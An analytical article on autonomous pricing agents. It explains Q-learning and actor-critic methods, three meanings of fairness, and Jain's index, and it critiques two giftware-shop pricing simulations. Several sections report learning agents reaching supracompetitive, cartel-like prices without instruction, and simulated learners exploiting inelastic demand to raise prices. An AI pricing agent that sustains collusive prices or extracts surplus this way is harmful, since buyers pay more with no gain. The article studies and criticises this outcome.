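# Profit and fairness among autonomous pricing agents

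## How pricing agents learn, and three meanings of a fair outcome

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices and changes its behaviour in response to results. Airlines and hotels have used pricing programs for decades, and online marketplaces brought them to ordinary shops. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Older programs follow rules a person wrote, such as "charge 1% less than the cheapest rival". Newer ones start with little or no knowledge of the market and learn by trial which prices earn most.

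When several sellers in one market let such agents set their prices, people ask whether the result is fair, but they often mean different things by "fair". They may be asking how evenly the sellers share the profit, or how much of that profit comes at buyers' expense. A market can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other, so it matters which one a study used.

### The learning loop

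Most pricing agents in the research literature use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. For a seller, the action is a price and the reward is usually profit. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in weekly steps. Each agent observes the market and sets prices for its products. A demand model, fitted to past transactions from a real online shop, predicts how much each seller sells at those prices. The simulator then calculates the profits, records the week's results and returns the updated market data to the agents, which adjust their pricing for the next week.

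Q-learning is the easiest version to follow in detail. The agent keeps a table with a row for every state of the market and a column for every price it could charge. In the basic market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the prices of the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that state. After each period the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

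new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new state)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how fast new experience displaces old, and δ is the weight on profit one period later. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a cell holds 4.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next state holds 4.20. The first cell's new value is 0.85 × 4.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 4.20), or about 4.04. The estimate rises because the price did slightly better than expected.

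An agent that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never learn about other prices. It therefore picks prices at random, most of the time at first and less often as it learns. Learning is slow because each period updates only one cell, and every cell needs many updates. With mid-range settings, the agents of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be about 590 days for a shop that changed its price once a minute. The experiment was meant as a proof of concept, and real sellers often use simpler methods. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), many firms fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks best on it, and often leave rivals out of the calculation.

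A table also becomes unmanageable once a seller has dozens of products or a continuous range of prices. Neural networks then replace it, commonly in a pair called an actor and a critic. The actor takes in the agent's observations and returns a price, and the critic estimates how much profit will follow. Training adjusts the critic so that its estimates move closer to the profits the seller earned, and adjusts the actor towards prices with high estimated profits. The algorithms that researchers have most often tried on competing sellers, such as MADDPG and MAPPO, are variants of this design.

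### Learning while rivals learn

The simplest way to train several sellers is independent training, in which each agent learns from its own data and treats its rivals as part of the market. But the rivals are learning too, so the market each agent faces keeps changing. Suppose an agent charges 12 while its rival charges 13, and sells 40 units. After a poor week, the rival drops its price to 11. The agent charges 12 again and sells only 20. Its sales estimate for that price is now wrong, although demand has not changed, and the rival may change its price again before the agent corrects the estimate. Experiments make learning harder still, because a random price from one seller adds noise to the other's data.

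Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the same action in the same state always leads to each result with the same probability. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, explains that simultaneous learning breaks this assumption, so independent learners may fail to converge, though they often do well enough in practice. *Multi-Agent Dynamic Pricing in a Blockchain Protocol Using Gaussian Bandits* (Asseman, Kornuta and colleagues, 2022) describes work from 2002 in which Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart had two Q-learning sellers compete. Results were good when one seller learned and the other kept its strategy fixed, but convergence was less likely when both learned.

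Centralised training is the usual remedy. During training, a critic sees the observations and prices of all the sellers, so it can link a fall in one seller's sales to a rival's price cut. Once training ends, each actor sets prices from its own observations alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, considers the method a natural fit for agents that cooperate and a possible one for competitors, depending on what information they can observe. That condition is demanding for rival shops because somebody has to hold everyone's data, which is trivial in a simulator but much harder between real companies.

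Sharing data in training also differs from sharing a goal. In the cooperative problems Amato describes, all agents receive one joint reward. Sellers trained on their combined profit would, by design, be pushed towards a cartel's price. If each critic instead estimates its own seller's profit, centralised training has no such target built in, and experiments are needed to find out where prices end up.

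### Competitive and joint-profit prices

A small market, which several research groups have used as a testing ground, shows what is at stake. Two sellers, A and B, offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 to supply. Each period 100 potential buyers choose between A, B and buying nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, the fraction that chooses A is

e^(8 − 4p₁) / (1 + e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂))

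where the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. That option matters. Without it, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) implies, nothing would limit the price that two cooperating sellers could charge.

The competitive price, which economists call the one-shot Nash price, is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Here it is about 1.47, well above the cost of 1, because the products differ and a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. The joint-profit price, about 1.93 here, is the one a monopolist or a cartel would choose to maximise the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive.

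Consumer surplus measures how much buyers gain from the market, which is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. Someone willing to pay 2.20 who pays 1.47 gains 0.73. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) calculates consumer surplus and total profit for this market at both benchmark prices. The same demand formula gives the middle row below, in which B keeps to the joint-profit price and A picks the best reply.

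| Prices | Units sold | Profit of A | Profit of B | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 (competitive) | 94 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| A 1.66, B 1.93 | 84 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Both 1.93 (joint-profit) | 73 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |

Moving from the competitive price to the joint-profit price costs buyers 38.8 and brings the sellers only 22.9. The remaining 15.9 is lost because 21 sales that would have benefited both sides no longer take place. The middle row shows why a cartel is fragile. When B charges 1.93, A can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 by undercutting B, and B has the same incentive to undercut A.

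One might expect learning agents to discover this and compete the price down. In this market, independent Q-learners mostly do not. Calvano and colleagues report a "profit gain", which is 0% when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the joint-profit maximum. Across their range of learning settings it came to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, each seller in the table would earn about 31.5. The agents had no instruction to collude and no channel for messages. (The result does not extend to every market and method. With identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that most standard learning algorithms ended near the competitive price.)

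Researchers disagree about why the prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut for a single period and saw the rival cut its own price, after which both prices climbed back. They read this as punishment, the mechanism that holds a human cartel together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and saw the same drop and recovery. But the pattern also appeared when they forced an agent to raise its price, which no cartel would want to punish. They then froze the agents and computed the best possible reply to each one. That reply would have increased profit by 17.5% on average, so undercutting was profitable if done well, but the agents had stopped experimenting before they discovered this.

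In their other test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took agents that had stopped learning and matched them with partners from different training runs. The average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and joint-profit prices to 13%, because each agent had adapted to one particular partner. The earlier team had already found that agents partly recover their profits if they keep learning with a new partner. The test covers table-based Q-learning in one model market, and I would not generalise its result to neural networks or language models. The dispute changes little for buyers, who pay the high price whatever its cause.

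### Three kinds of fairness

Fairness between sellers is about how evenly competing sellers divide profit or revenue. Fairness to buyers is about how sellers as a group and buyers as a group divide the gains from trade. Fairness among buyers is about whether different buyers pay similar prices for the same thing.

The first two meanings of fairness conflict in the table above. A and B split their profit equally at both the joint-profit price and the competitive price, so a measure of fairness between sellers rates both outcomes as perfectly fair, but buyers are 38.8 worse off at the joint-profit price. If A breaks the cartel by undercutting, the split of profit goes from 50/50 to 67/33. Anyone who judged the market by the division of profit alone would count this as a loss of fairness, even though consumer surplus rises from 32.7 to 45.8.

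Simulated markets produce a more extreme form of the same pattern. Bichler and colleagues tested sellers that used language models in a market where products were identical and price only determined how a fixed surplus was divided. In one run, four sellers settled on the highest price buyers would accept. Each took a quarter of the profit, and buyers got none of the surplus. In another run, one of three sellers took all the profit, but prices had fallen so far that buyers kept 95% of the surplus. These are single runs, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

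There is more than one possible benchmark for fairness to buyers. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) considers a single sale between one seller and one buyer and scores it by how evenly they divide the gain. Suppose the seller would accept as little as 0.2 and the buyer would pay up to 0.8. Any price in between yields a total gain of 0.6. At a price of 0.7, the seller gains 0.5 and the buyer gains 0.1, while at 0.5 each gains 0.3. One version of the score counts only the smaller gain, so a price of 0.5 scores three times as high as a price of 0.7.

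An equal split is a different standard from a competitive price. In the two-seller market, buyers receive 62% of the total gain at the competitive price, and an equal split would require a price of about 1.63, which is above the competitive level. Studies of pricing algorithms mostly use the competitive price as their benchmark. It has the advantage of describing what buyers would get if the sellers competed, and it does not depend on a view about what sellers deserve.

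Prices can be fair among buyers even when buyers as a group do badly. In the cartel row, every customer faces the same price of 1.93 at either shop. *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Maestre and colleagues, 2018) defines a fair policy as one with similar prices across groups of customers, so a uniform monopoly price is perfectly fair by that definition. Equal prices are only one possible standard of fairness. If one group can afford less, fewer of its members buy at an equal price. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites a proof by Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei that four such standards (equality of prices, of demand, of consumer surplus and of the experience of those who do not buy) cannot all hold at once.

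An outcome can meet one of these goals but not another, so a designer who cares about more than one has to measure them separately. *FairMarket-RL* (2025) describes a system in which a language model gives two scores after each round of trading, one for fairness to the buyer and one for fairness between the sellers.

### Measuring how evenly sellers share

Most studies that report a "fairness" figure for competing pricing agents use Jain's index. It comes from computer networking. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted to express how evenly users share a resource such as network capacity. For N sellers with profits x₁ to x_N,

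J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N × (x₁² + … + x_N²))

The index is 1 when all N sellers earn equal profits and 1/N when one seller takes everything. If k sellers share the profit equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/N, which makes intermediate values easy to interpret.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, runs the other way. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of sellers:

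G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, each pair counted once) / (N × total profit)

It is 0 when all shares are equal and reaches at most (N − 1)/N, when one seller has everything.

If four sellers earn profits of 70, 20, 5 and 5, the total is 100 and the squares add up to 4,900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 5,350. Jain's index is therefore 10,000 / (4 × 5,350), or about 0.47. The gaps between pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210, so the Gini coefficient is 210 / (4 × 100) = 0.525. Its maximum for four sellers is 0.75.

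Jain's index is an old acquaintance of competition economists in a different form. Write each seller's profit as a share s of the total, and the formula becomes

J = 1 / (N × (s₁² + … + s_N²))

Competition authorities judge how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares, normally shares of sales. In the example, the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.535. Jain's index is the inverse of this number divided by the number of sellers, so it is 1 / (4 × 0.535), or about 0.47, as before.

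For two sellers the conversion is simple enough to tabulate.

| Split of profit | Larger share ÷ smaller | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 66/34 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 71/29 | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 86/14 | 6.1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 96/4 | 24 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 100/0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The index can be close to 1 even when earnings are quite unequal. If one of two sellers earns almost twice as much as the other, the index is still 0.91. The minimum value also depends on the number of sellers. In a market of two, an index of 0.50 means that one seller earns everything, but in a market of four, the index is also 0.50 when two sellers split everything equally. Comparing raw values between markets of different sizes is therefore misleading.

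More important for buyers, the index depends only on each seller's share of the total profit. If every profit in the example were ten times larger, at 700, 200, 50 and 50, Jain's index would still be 0.47. Jain, Chiu and Hawe wanted this property because a measure of sharing should not depend on whether profits are counted in dollars or cents. In a market, it means the index does not reflect how much the sellers took from buyers in total.

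Jain's index can even rise when sellers take more from buyers. The same paper proves that giving every user an equal extra amount never lowers the index and raises it whenever shares were unequal. Suppose a general price rise brings each of the four sellers another 25. Their profits become 95, 45, 30 and 30, and the index climbs from 0.47 to 0.78, although no profit has moved between sellers and buyers have paid 100 more.

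Jain's index and the Gini coefficient also require non-negative amounts, but profits can be negative. Three sellers with profits of 5, −1 and −1 have a Jain's index of 0.11, below the minimum of one third for non-negative amounts, and a Gini coefficient of 1.33. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Amma, 2026) reports an index of 0.17 and a Gini coefficient of −1.08 for three sellers whose training method lost money on average, so neither number describes how the sellers shared profits.

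Finally, in their 1984 paper, Jain, Chiu and Hawe deliberately left open which amount goes into the formula, and that choice can change whether a seller appears to be ahead or behind. In one of the simulations of Asseman and colleagues, three agents competed to sell answers to database queries, starting from different prices. The one that started cheapest served the most queries but earned the least revenue. Equal amounts may also be the wrong target where sellers differ. If one customer of a network has paid twice as much as another, Jain, Chiu and Hawe divide each customer's allocation by what that customer is entitled to before applying the formula. There is no agreed figure for the profit a shop is entitled to, and even in a perfectly competitive market, a seller with lower costs or a better product would earn more than its rivals.

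## Four giftware sellers: high revenue and unequal shares

In the weekly simulator of Hazenberg and colleagues, four rule-based sellers took in an average of £22,817 each over two simulated years. They shared the revenue almost equally, with a Jain's index of 0.99. When four sellers each learned independently, the average rose to £997,669 and the index fell to 0.58. Hazenberg and colleagues conclude that adaptive pricing raises revenue but reduces stability and fairness.

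Fairness here means an even split between sellers, and none of the measures includes the buyers, who paid the extra £975,000 per seller. The simulated buyers hardly reacted to prices, which probably explains much of the result.

### One shop's records, four sellers

The team from the University of Amsterdam and the accounting firm KPMG started with a public dataset of just over a million transactions at a British online giftware shop from December 2009 to December 2011. (Amma built a second benchmark on data from the same shop.) They kept the purchases of registered customers, removed returns and errors, and added up each product's weekly sales. This gave them 8,777 product-weeks, each described by 21 features such as price, season, sales in recent weeks and price relative to similar products.

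On these data they trained LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict weekly sales. It explained 74% of the variation in sales on the test data, and an average of 59% when they repeated the test on different slices of the data. That is respectable for a forecast, but the simulator has the harder task of predicting what would happen at prices the shop may never have charged.

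The four simulated sellers offered the same five products, with the same costs and starting prices, so any gap in revenue came from how they priced and from chance. Each experiment ran for 30 episodes of 104 weeks, and the team repeated every experiment eight times.

### Fixed rules and three kinds of learner

Hazenberg and colleagues took five pricing rules from common retail practice. One seller adds a fixed markup to its costs. Another charges 1–5% less than the average rival in the same product category, subject to a minimum margin. A third stays close to its historical prices. A fourth raises prices after demand rises and lowers them after it falls, and a fifth charges more in busy seasons. None of these sellers learns. The all-rule market mixes sellers with different rules.

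Rules of this kind are a sensible comparison because real shops use them. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that such rules are still far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning. A typical tool lets a seller specify what should happen when its offer is the cheapest and when it is not.

The three learning methods use much the same inputs, including rivals' prices, recent demand, market share and the time of year. They differ in how they choose a price and whose data they learn from.

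MADDPG is an actor-critic method with centralised training. The actor can choose a price change of any size within its range, and the agent explores by adding random noise to that choice.

MADQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Each seller trains independently and picks from a fixed set of price changes between −10% and +10%.

QMIX also chooses from a fixed set of changes, but a second network, the mixer, combines several value estimates into one joint estimate. The mixer is designed so that the joint estimate never falls when an individual estimate rises. Choosing the action with the highest value under each individual estimate therefore also gives the combination with the highest joint estimate.

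The mixer's effect depends on whose values it combines. Joining four rival sellers under one reward would train them as a cartel, while joining one seller's five products would only help that seller price its range as a whole. Hazenberg and colleagues write of coordination between agents, but their diagram joins networks for individual products, which suggests the second reading.

All three methods reward an agent for increasing its revenue and penalize it for large price changes. Costs enter through a price floor, which is 5% above cost in the QMIX design. Hazenberg and colleagues describe no price ceiling. The "return" they report is also revenue, so their results do not show the sellers' profits.

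### Revenue and shares in eight markets

| Sellers in the market | Mean revenue per seller | Jain's index | Volatility of market shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rule-based | £22,817 | 0.990 | 0.0 |
| 4 MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.882 | 9.5 |
| 4 QMIX | £393,121 | 0.695 | 17.5 |
| 4 MADQN | £997,669 | 0.584 | 22.4 |
| 2 MADDPG, 2 MADQN | £709,224 | 0.529 | 16.9 |
| 2 MADDPG, 2 QMIX | £213,682 | 0.642 | 16.4 |
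| 1 MADDPG, 3 rule-based | £75,734 | 0.990 | 1.1 |
| 1 MADQN, 3 rule-based | £945,045 | 0.999 | 0.7 |

In the first four rows, where all sellers use the same approach, higher revenue comes with less equality. Multiplying the index by four gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.5 for the all-MADDPG market and 2.3 for the all-MADQN market. Equality varied a lot across the eight runs, with a spread of 0.16 around the MADQN index.

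A market with a low index can still leave every seller better off than under the rules. For example, a hypothetical split of 60/20/15/5 gives an index of 0.59, close to the MADQN result. At MADQN's total revenue of almost £4 million, the smallest of those sellers would take in about £200,000, nearly nine times as much as the average rule-based seller.

The tradeoff between revenue and equality is less clear in the mixed markets. Two MADDPG and two MADQN sellers shared revenue less equally than four MADQN sellers did, and they also earned less on average. The same happened when MADDPG sellers faced QMIX sellers. An index of 0.53 in a market of four is close to the 0.50 that results when two sellers split all the revenue evenly. The most likely explanation is that the two MADQN sellers took most of the revenue because the MADDPG sellers were more cautious. If so, the inequality came from the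 mix of methods and did not come with higher revenue.

### Demand that hardly reacts to price

Hazenberg and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price by multiplying the prices in their test data by factors from 0.5 to 2.5, keeping all other features fixed, and predicting sales with LightGBM. The price elasticity was −0.072, so a 10% price rise reduces sales by about 0.7%.

At that elasticity, doubling a price cuts sales by about 5% and raises revenue by about 90%. Revenue rises with price whenever the elasticity is between 0 and −1. A seller that faces −0.072 at every price always gains by charging more, so even a cartel would have no joint-profit price to aim for. In the two-seller market used earlier to define the benchmark prices, raising the price 31%, from the competitive price to the joint-profit price, reduced sales by 22%. The same increase here would reduce sales by about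 2%.

Hazenberg and colleagues write that several of the learners, including MADQN and QMIX, "exploited this inelasticity by raising prices across episodes", and they expect that more responsive buyers would restrain such behaviour. They list the inelasticity as a limit on how far the results generalise. It also affects how to interpret the study's own results, because the size of the revenue gain depends on it.

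Weak demand response can also explain the unequal shares. Suppose two sellers start at the same price, and one raises its prices by 3% a week and the other by 4%. By the last week of an episode, the second charges 2.7 times as much as the first. In most markets it would have lost nearly all its customers by then. With an elasticity of −0.072, it keeps almost all of them and takes in about 2.5 times as much revenue as the first. Jain's index would then mostly reflect which sellers raised prices fastest, and the most expensive seller would earn the most. Hazenberg and colleagues do not report price levels, so this is an inference, but it fits both the high revenue and the low index.

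Two features of the demand model make runaway prices more likely. The records come from a single shop and contain no rivals' prices, so LightGBM could not learn how many customers would leave for a cheaper competitor. LightGBM is also built from decision trees, so it predicts the same sales for every price above the highest one in its training data, and raising a price beyond that point loses no customers.

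### Is the elasticity believable?

Hazenberg and colleagues consider inelastic demand typical of giftware. Buyers of gifts may well care less about price than buyers of groceries, but an elasticity of −0.072 is extreme. A shop facing such demand could have nearly doubled its revenue by doubling its prices, while buying and packing fewer goods. A profitable business is unlikely to have overlooked this for two years.

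A more mundane explanation is that the model learned to forecast sales without isolating the effect of price. Shops tend to charge more for things that sell well. If a popular mug costs £6 and an unpopular one costs £3, a model that pools their data will associate higher prices with higher sales, even if every customer would buy fewer mugs at a higher price. Chanprapan, working with data from an online furniture retailer, describes the same problem in models trained on past discounts. Gupta and Kamble (2026) show in *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* that such confounding can reverse the sign of the estimated price effect.

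The choice of method adds to this. Olszewski (2026), a data scientist at the online marketplace Allegro, warns that a single machine-learning model with price as one input among many will shrink part of the price effect towards zero. LightGBM was such a model, and recent sales were among its most important inputs. If a price rise last month has already reduced sales, the model can attribute this month's low sales to last month's low sales rather than to the price. The test also held past sales fixed, so it left out any effect that builds up over several weeks. The simulator updates past sales as it runs, so demand there may have been somewhat more responsive to price than −0.072.

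Bulk discounts can push the estimate away from zero, unlike some other flaws in the data. The shop charged 58.5% less per unit on orders of 10 to 50 items than on smaller orders, so low prices would coincide with large sales even if nobody reacted to a price change. Gupta and Kamble, who used records from the same shop, mention order size and customer type as reasons why prices vary, and note that the data omit days without sales. They found fewer than four distinct prices per product on average. In one of their two tests on these data, only 39% of the estimated price slopes were negative in the median run, and they decline to interpret the slopes as price responses.

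Ao, Jiang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing*, found very different elasticities for the same shop. They kept only the 810 products that passed a filter, which required, among other things, an elasticity between −4.5 and −1. Their sample therefore cannot show what is typical, and they caution that the fit "describes observed sales, not causal demand". Still, the choice of elasticity matters greatly to a pricing agent. At an elasticity of −2, doubling a price cuts sales by three quarters and halves revenue, so the strategy that earned the MADQN sellers high revenue would have sharply reduced it.

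### Who pays for the extra revenue

Revenue is what buyers spend. Over two years, they spent about £91,000 in the all-rule market and almost £4 million in the all-MADQN market. If sales reacted to prices as weakly as the estimate implies, buyers received no more goods for the extra money.

At this elasticity, a product that sells 100 units at £1 sells about 95 at £2, so revenue rises from £100 to £190. The seller also saves the cost of five units. Customers who still buy pay £95 more in total, and those who stop buying lose about £2 of consumer surplus. Nearly all of the seller's gain is money that buyers would otherwise have kept, so very little of it is new value.

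The study's "social welfare" score is the sellers' total revenue multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. If all four sellers doubled their prices, their shares would stay the same and the score would rise by about 90%, but a measure of welfare that included buyers would fall slightly, because a few sales that benefited both buyer and seller would no longer happen.

The reported gain of 4,272% over rule-based sellers is also less informative than it looks. A cost-plus seller charges whatever markup its programmer chose. Because demand responds so weakly to price, the programmer could nearly double the seller's revenue, and roughly halve the learners' advantage, just by doubling its price. Hazenberg and colleagues did not calculate a competitive price for their market, so the £22,817 earned under these particular rules does not indicate what sellers would earn under competition.

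### Do rule-based rivals restrain a lone learner?

Shares were nearly equal and hardly moved in the two markets with one learner and three rule-based sellers. Hazenberg and colleagues infer that rule-based rivals can restrain a learner that would otherwise destabilise the market. If that were right, a marketplace could tolerate a few aggressive agents as long as most shops kept to simple rules.

The revenue figures do not support this reading. With one MADQN seller and three rule-based ones, the mean revenue is £945,045 and Jain's index is 0.9991. If the £945,045 is the learner's revenue alone and the others earned about £23,000 each, as they did when competing only with each other, the index would be 0.29, close to its minimum of 0.25. If it is the average of all four sellers, an index of 0.9991 would require each of them to have earned roughly that amount, so competing with a learner must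 have increased the rule-based sellers' revenue about 41-fold.

A seller that matches its rivals' average price could follow a learner's price up at least part of the way, but a cost-plus seller could not, because its rule ignores rivals. If all four sellers did raise their prices together, the rules did not restrain the learner, and buyers paid about as much as in the all-MADQN market. Alternatively, the revenue and the index may cover different periods, since the revenue figure averages all 30 episodes. Whatever the cause, the two numbers cannot both describe a single learner restrained by its rivals.

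The figures for the market with a lone MADDPG seller have the same problem. If the learner earned £75,734 and the others about £23,000 each, the index would be 0.71, not the reported 0.99. Hazenberg and colleagues also write that total revenue in this market "modestly rises to £628,016", but four sellers averaging £75,734 would earn only £302,936 in total. A total of £628,016 would also not be a modest rise, since it is nearly seven times the roughly £91,000 that four rule-based sellers earned between them.

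Other evidence gives little reason to expect rules to keep prices down. Bichler and colleagues tested an adaptive language-model agent against simple rules. The agent took an 84% share against a rule that undercuts the last price, and it followed another rule up to the price ceiling.

Prices depend heavily on which rules people choose. Hillenbrand and colleagues had participants build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. Two sets of rules then competed for 50 periods, with prices from 2 to 10 and no costs, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and some could pick from ready-made strategies. Most of these changes to the dashboard raised prices. Prices were highest when it offered a tit-for-tat rule, which responds to a rival's price in kind. The researchers also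 worked out that two sellers with suitable rules could sustain any price from 2 to 10, with neither able to gain by switching to another rule. Fixed rules may therefore lead to low or high prices, depending partly on which rules the software company offers.

### What the other measures can show

Hazenberg and colleagues also report a "Nash equilibrium proximity", which measures how stable prices are rather than whether sellers reached the competitive price. The score is one minus ten times the average size of recent price changes, with a minimum of zero. If prices move by 1% a week on average, the score is 0.90, and if they do not move, it is 1.

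Steady prices are not necessarily competitive, since a cartel that never changed its price would get a perfect score. The study's highest score, 0.9999, came from the market with one MADDPG seller and three rule-based ones, and shows only that prices there had almost stopped moving. A proper test would check whether any seller could earn more by changing its price while the others kept theirs. If −0.072 describes the response to a single seller's price, every seller in these markets could have earned more by raising its price.

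A related measure, "price convergence", divides the standard deviation of prices by the highest price and subtracts the result from one. For four positive prices, this cannot give a value below about 0.4, but the reported value for four MADQN sellers is 0.01, so either the formula or the reported value must be wrong.

The significance test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, whatever the learners did. Hazenberg and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the revenue of four learners with that of four rule-based sellers. This test calculates how often chance alone would produce differences within pairs at least as lopsided as those observed. Four pairs have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of gains and losses. Even if all four sellers gain, the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, which is what the researchers report. They suggest adding more agents. Comparing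 the eight independent runs would have been simpler, as eight gains out of eight give a p-value of about 0.008.

Finally, the stated training settings are hard to reconcile with the MADQN result. These agents start by choosing every price change at random, and the share of random choices is multiplied by 0.995 after each episode, so it would still be 86% after 30 episodes. Random changes leave the expected price unchanged if increases and decreases are equally likely. Raising prices by 10% in the other 14% of weeks would then increase the expected price only about fourfold by the end of an episode. That is far too little to explain revenue 44 times that of the rule-based sellers, unless those sellers had cut their own prices drastically. Perhaps the program reduced the share every week instead of every episode, in which case the agents would have reached the minimum of 5% random choices during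 the sixth episode.

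## Three retail sellers: joint training raises both profit and equality

In a second benchmark built on the giftware shop's records, Amma simulated three competing sellers. Two of the three methods that trained agents on data from the whole market earned more on average than agents that learned alone, and they also split the profit more evenly. This differs from the earlier pattern, in which higher earnings came with less equal shares. Amma still describes a tradeoff between profit and fairness, because the most profitable method split profit slightly less evenly than the second most profitable.

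That tradeoff is too small to mean much. How joint training raised profits matters more, because sellers can earn more and split profits more evenly just by no longer undercutting each other. Amma reports no price levels, so any answer has to rest on the market's design and on similar experiments elsewhere.

### Small price cuts win many customers

Amma kept about 19,000 transactions for the shop's 50 best-selling products and trained CatBoost, a decision-tree program similar to LightGBM, to predict monthly demand. The model explained 65% of the variation in the validation data. In the simulator, each seller makes 24 monthly pricing decisions and must stay within 30% of a reference price. The simulator adds random noise to demand, with a standard deviation of about 730 units. Amma trained every method for 400 episodes and repeated the training with ten random seeds, which vary the starting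 networks and the random events.

A softmax rule with a "competition intensity" of 10 divides demand among the sellers. Amma does not print the formula. In its usual form, with prices as fractions of the reference price, seller 1's share is

e^(−10p₁) / (e^(−10p₁) + e^(−10p₂) + e^(−10p₃))

If three sellers all charge 1.00, each gets a third of sales. If one drops its price to 0.90, its term becomes e¹ ≈ 2.72 times each rival's. Its share of sales rises to 2.72/4.72, or about 58%, and each rival's falls to 21%. With a reference price of £1 and total demand fixed at 100 units, the seller that cut its price earns £51.90 in revenue and each rival earns £21.20. Jain's index for revenue falls from 1 to about 0.83.

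When all three sellers charge the same price, one that cuts its price by 1% sells about 6.7% more. Hazenberg and colleagues' demand estimate implied an increase of 0.07%. In their market, a seller could earn more than its rivals by raising prices faster than they did. Here the seller with the lower price earns more, so profits are most equal when all three charge similar prices, whether low or high.

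### What each method learns from

Independent DDPG (IDDPG) gives each seller an actor and a critic that learn only from that seller's own observations and prices. MADDPG, the actor-critic method from the four-seller study, uses the same kind of learner but trains each critic on information about the whole market and every seller's prices. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of shared information.

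MAPPO's actor assigns probabilities to prices instead of choosing a single one. After each episode, the update makes prices that did better than the critic predicted more likely, and prices that did worse less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to raise any price's probability by more than 20% of its old value in one round of updates. This prevents a few lucky months from changing the whole strategy. MAPPO learns only from recent episodes, and all sellers share one critic, which estimates the value of the whole market's state.

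MASAC reuses old experience, as the two DDPG methods do, but also rewards agents for keeping their prices somewhat random so that they continue to explore. Each seller has two critics, a common way to guard against overestimating future profit, and both use information from the whole market.

| Method | Critic's information | Average profit | Standard deviation across seeds | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
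|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Whole market, one shared critic | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| MADDPG | Whole market, one critic per seller | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| IDDPG | Own data only | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| MASAC | Whole market, two critics per seller | −0.007 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −1.08 |

### A tradeoff of 0.02

Amma recommends MAPPO when profit matters most and MADDPG when fairness does. The choice depends on a gap of 0.02 in Jain's index. If one seller leads and the other two earn equal amounts, an index of 0.94 means a split of about 45/27/27, and 0.96 means about 43/29/29. Under the softmax rule, one seller's lasting price cut of 5.6% would produce the first revenue split, and a cut of 4.6% the second.

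Even the two trailing sellers might prefer MAPPO, the "less fair" method. With these splits, each would earn about 11% more than under MADDPG because the total profit is larger. IDDPG produces less profit and less equality than either method, and its index of 0.78 corresponds to a split of about 58/21/21. The results for the three methods that made money show little sign that sellers must give up profit to share it more evenly.

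The evidence that joint training raises profit is weak. MAPPO's average is 0.29 above IDDPG's, but with ten runs per method and such large standard deviations, the standard error of that gap is about 0.42. The gap between MAPPO and MADDPG is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.32. Chance could easily produce either gap. If the true gap between MAPPO and IDDPG were 0.29, a study would need around 165 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing runs with the same seed might reduce that number, but Amma does not report such a comparison. Amma also reports no measure of spread for Jain's index, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gain in equality is.

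Amma also credits MAPPO with significantly lower variance than MADDPG and MASAC, but its standard deviation is higher than either of theirs.

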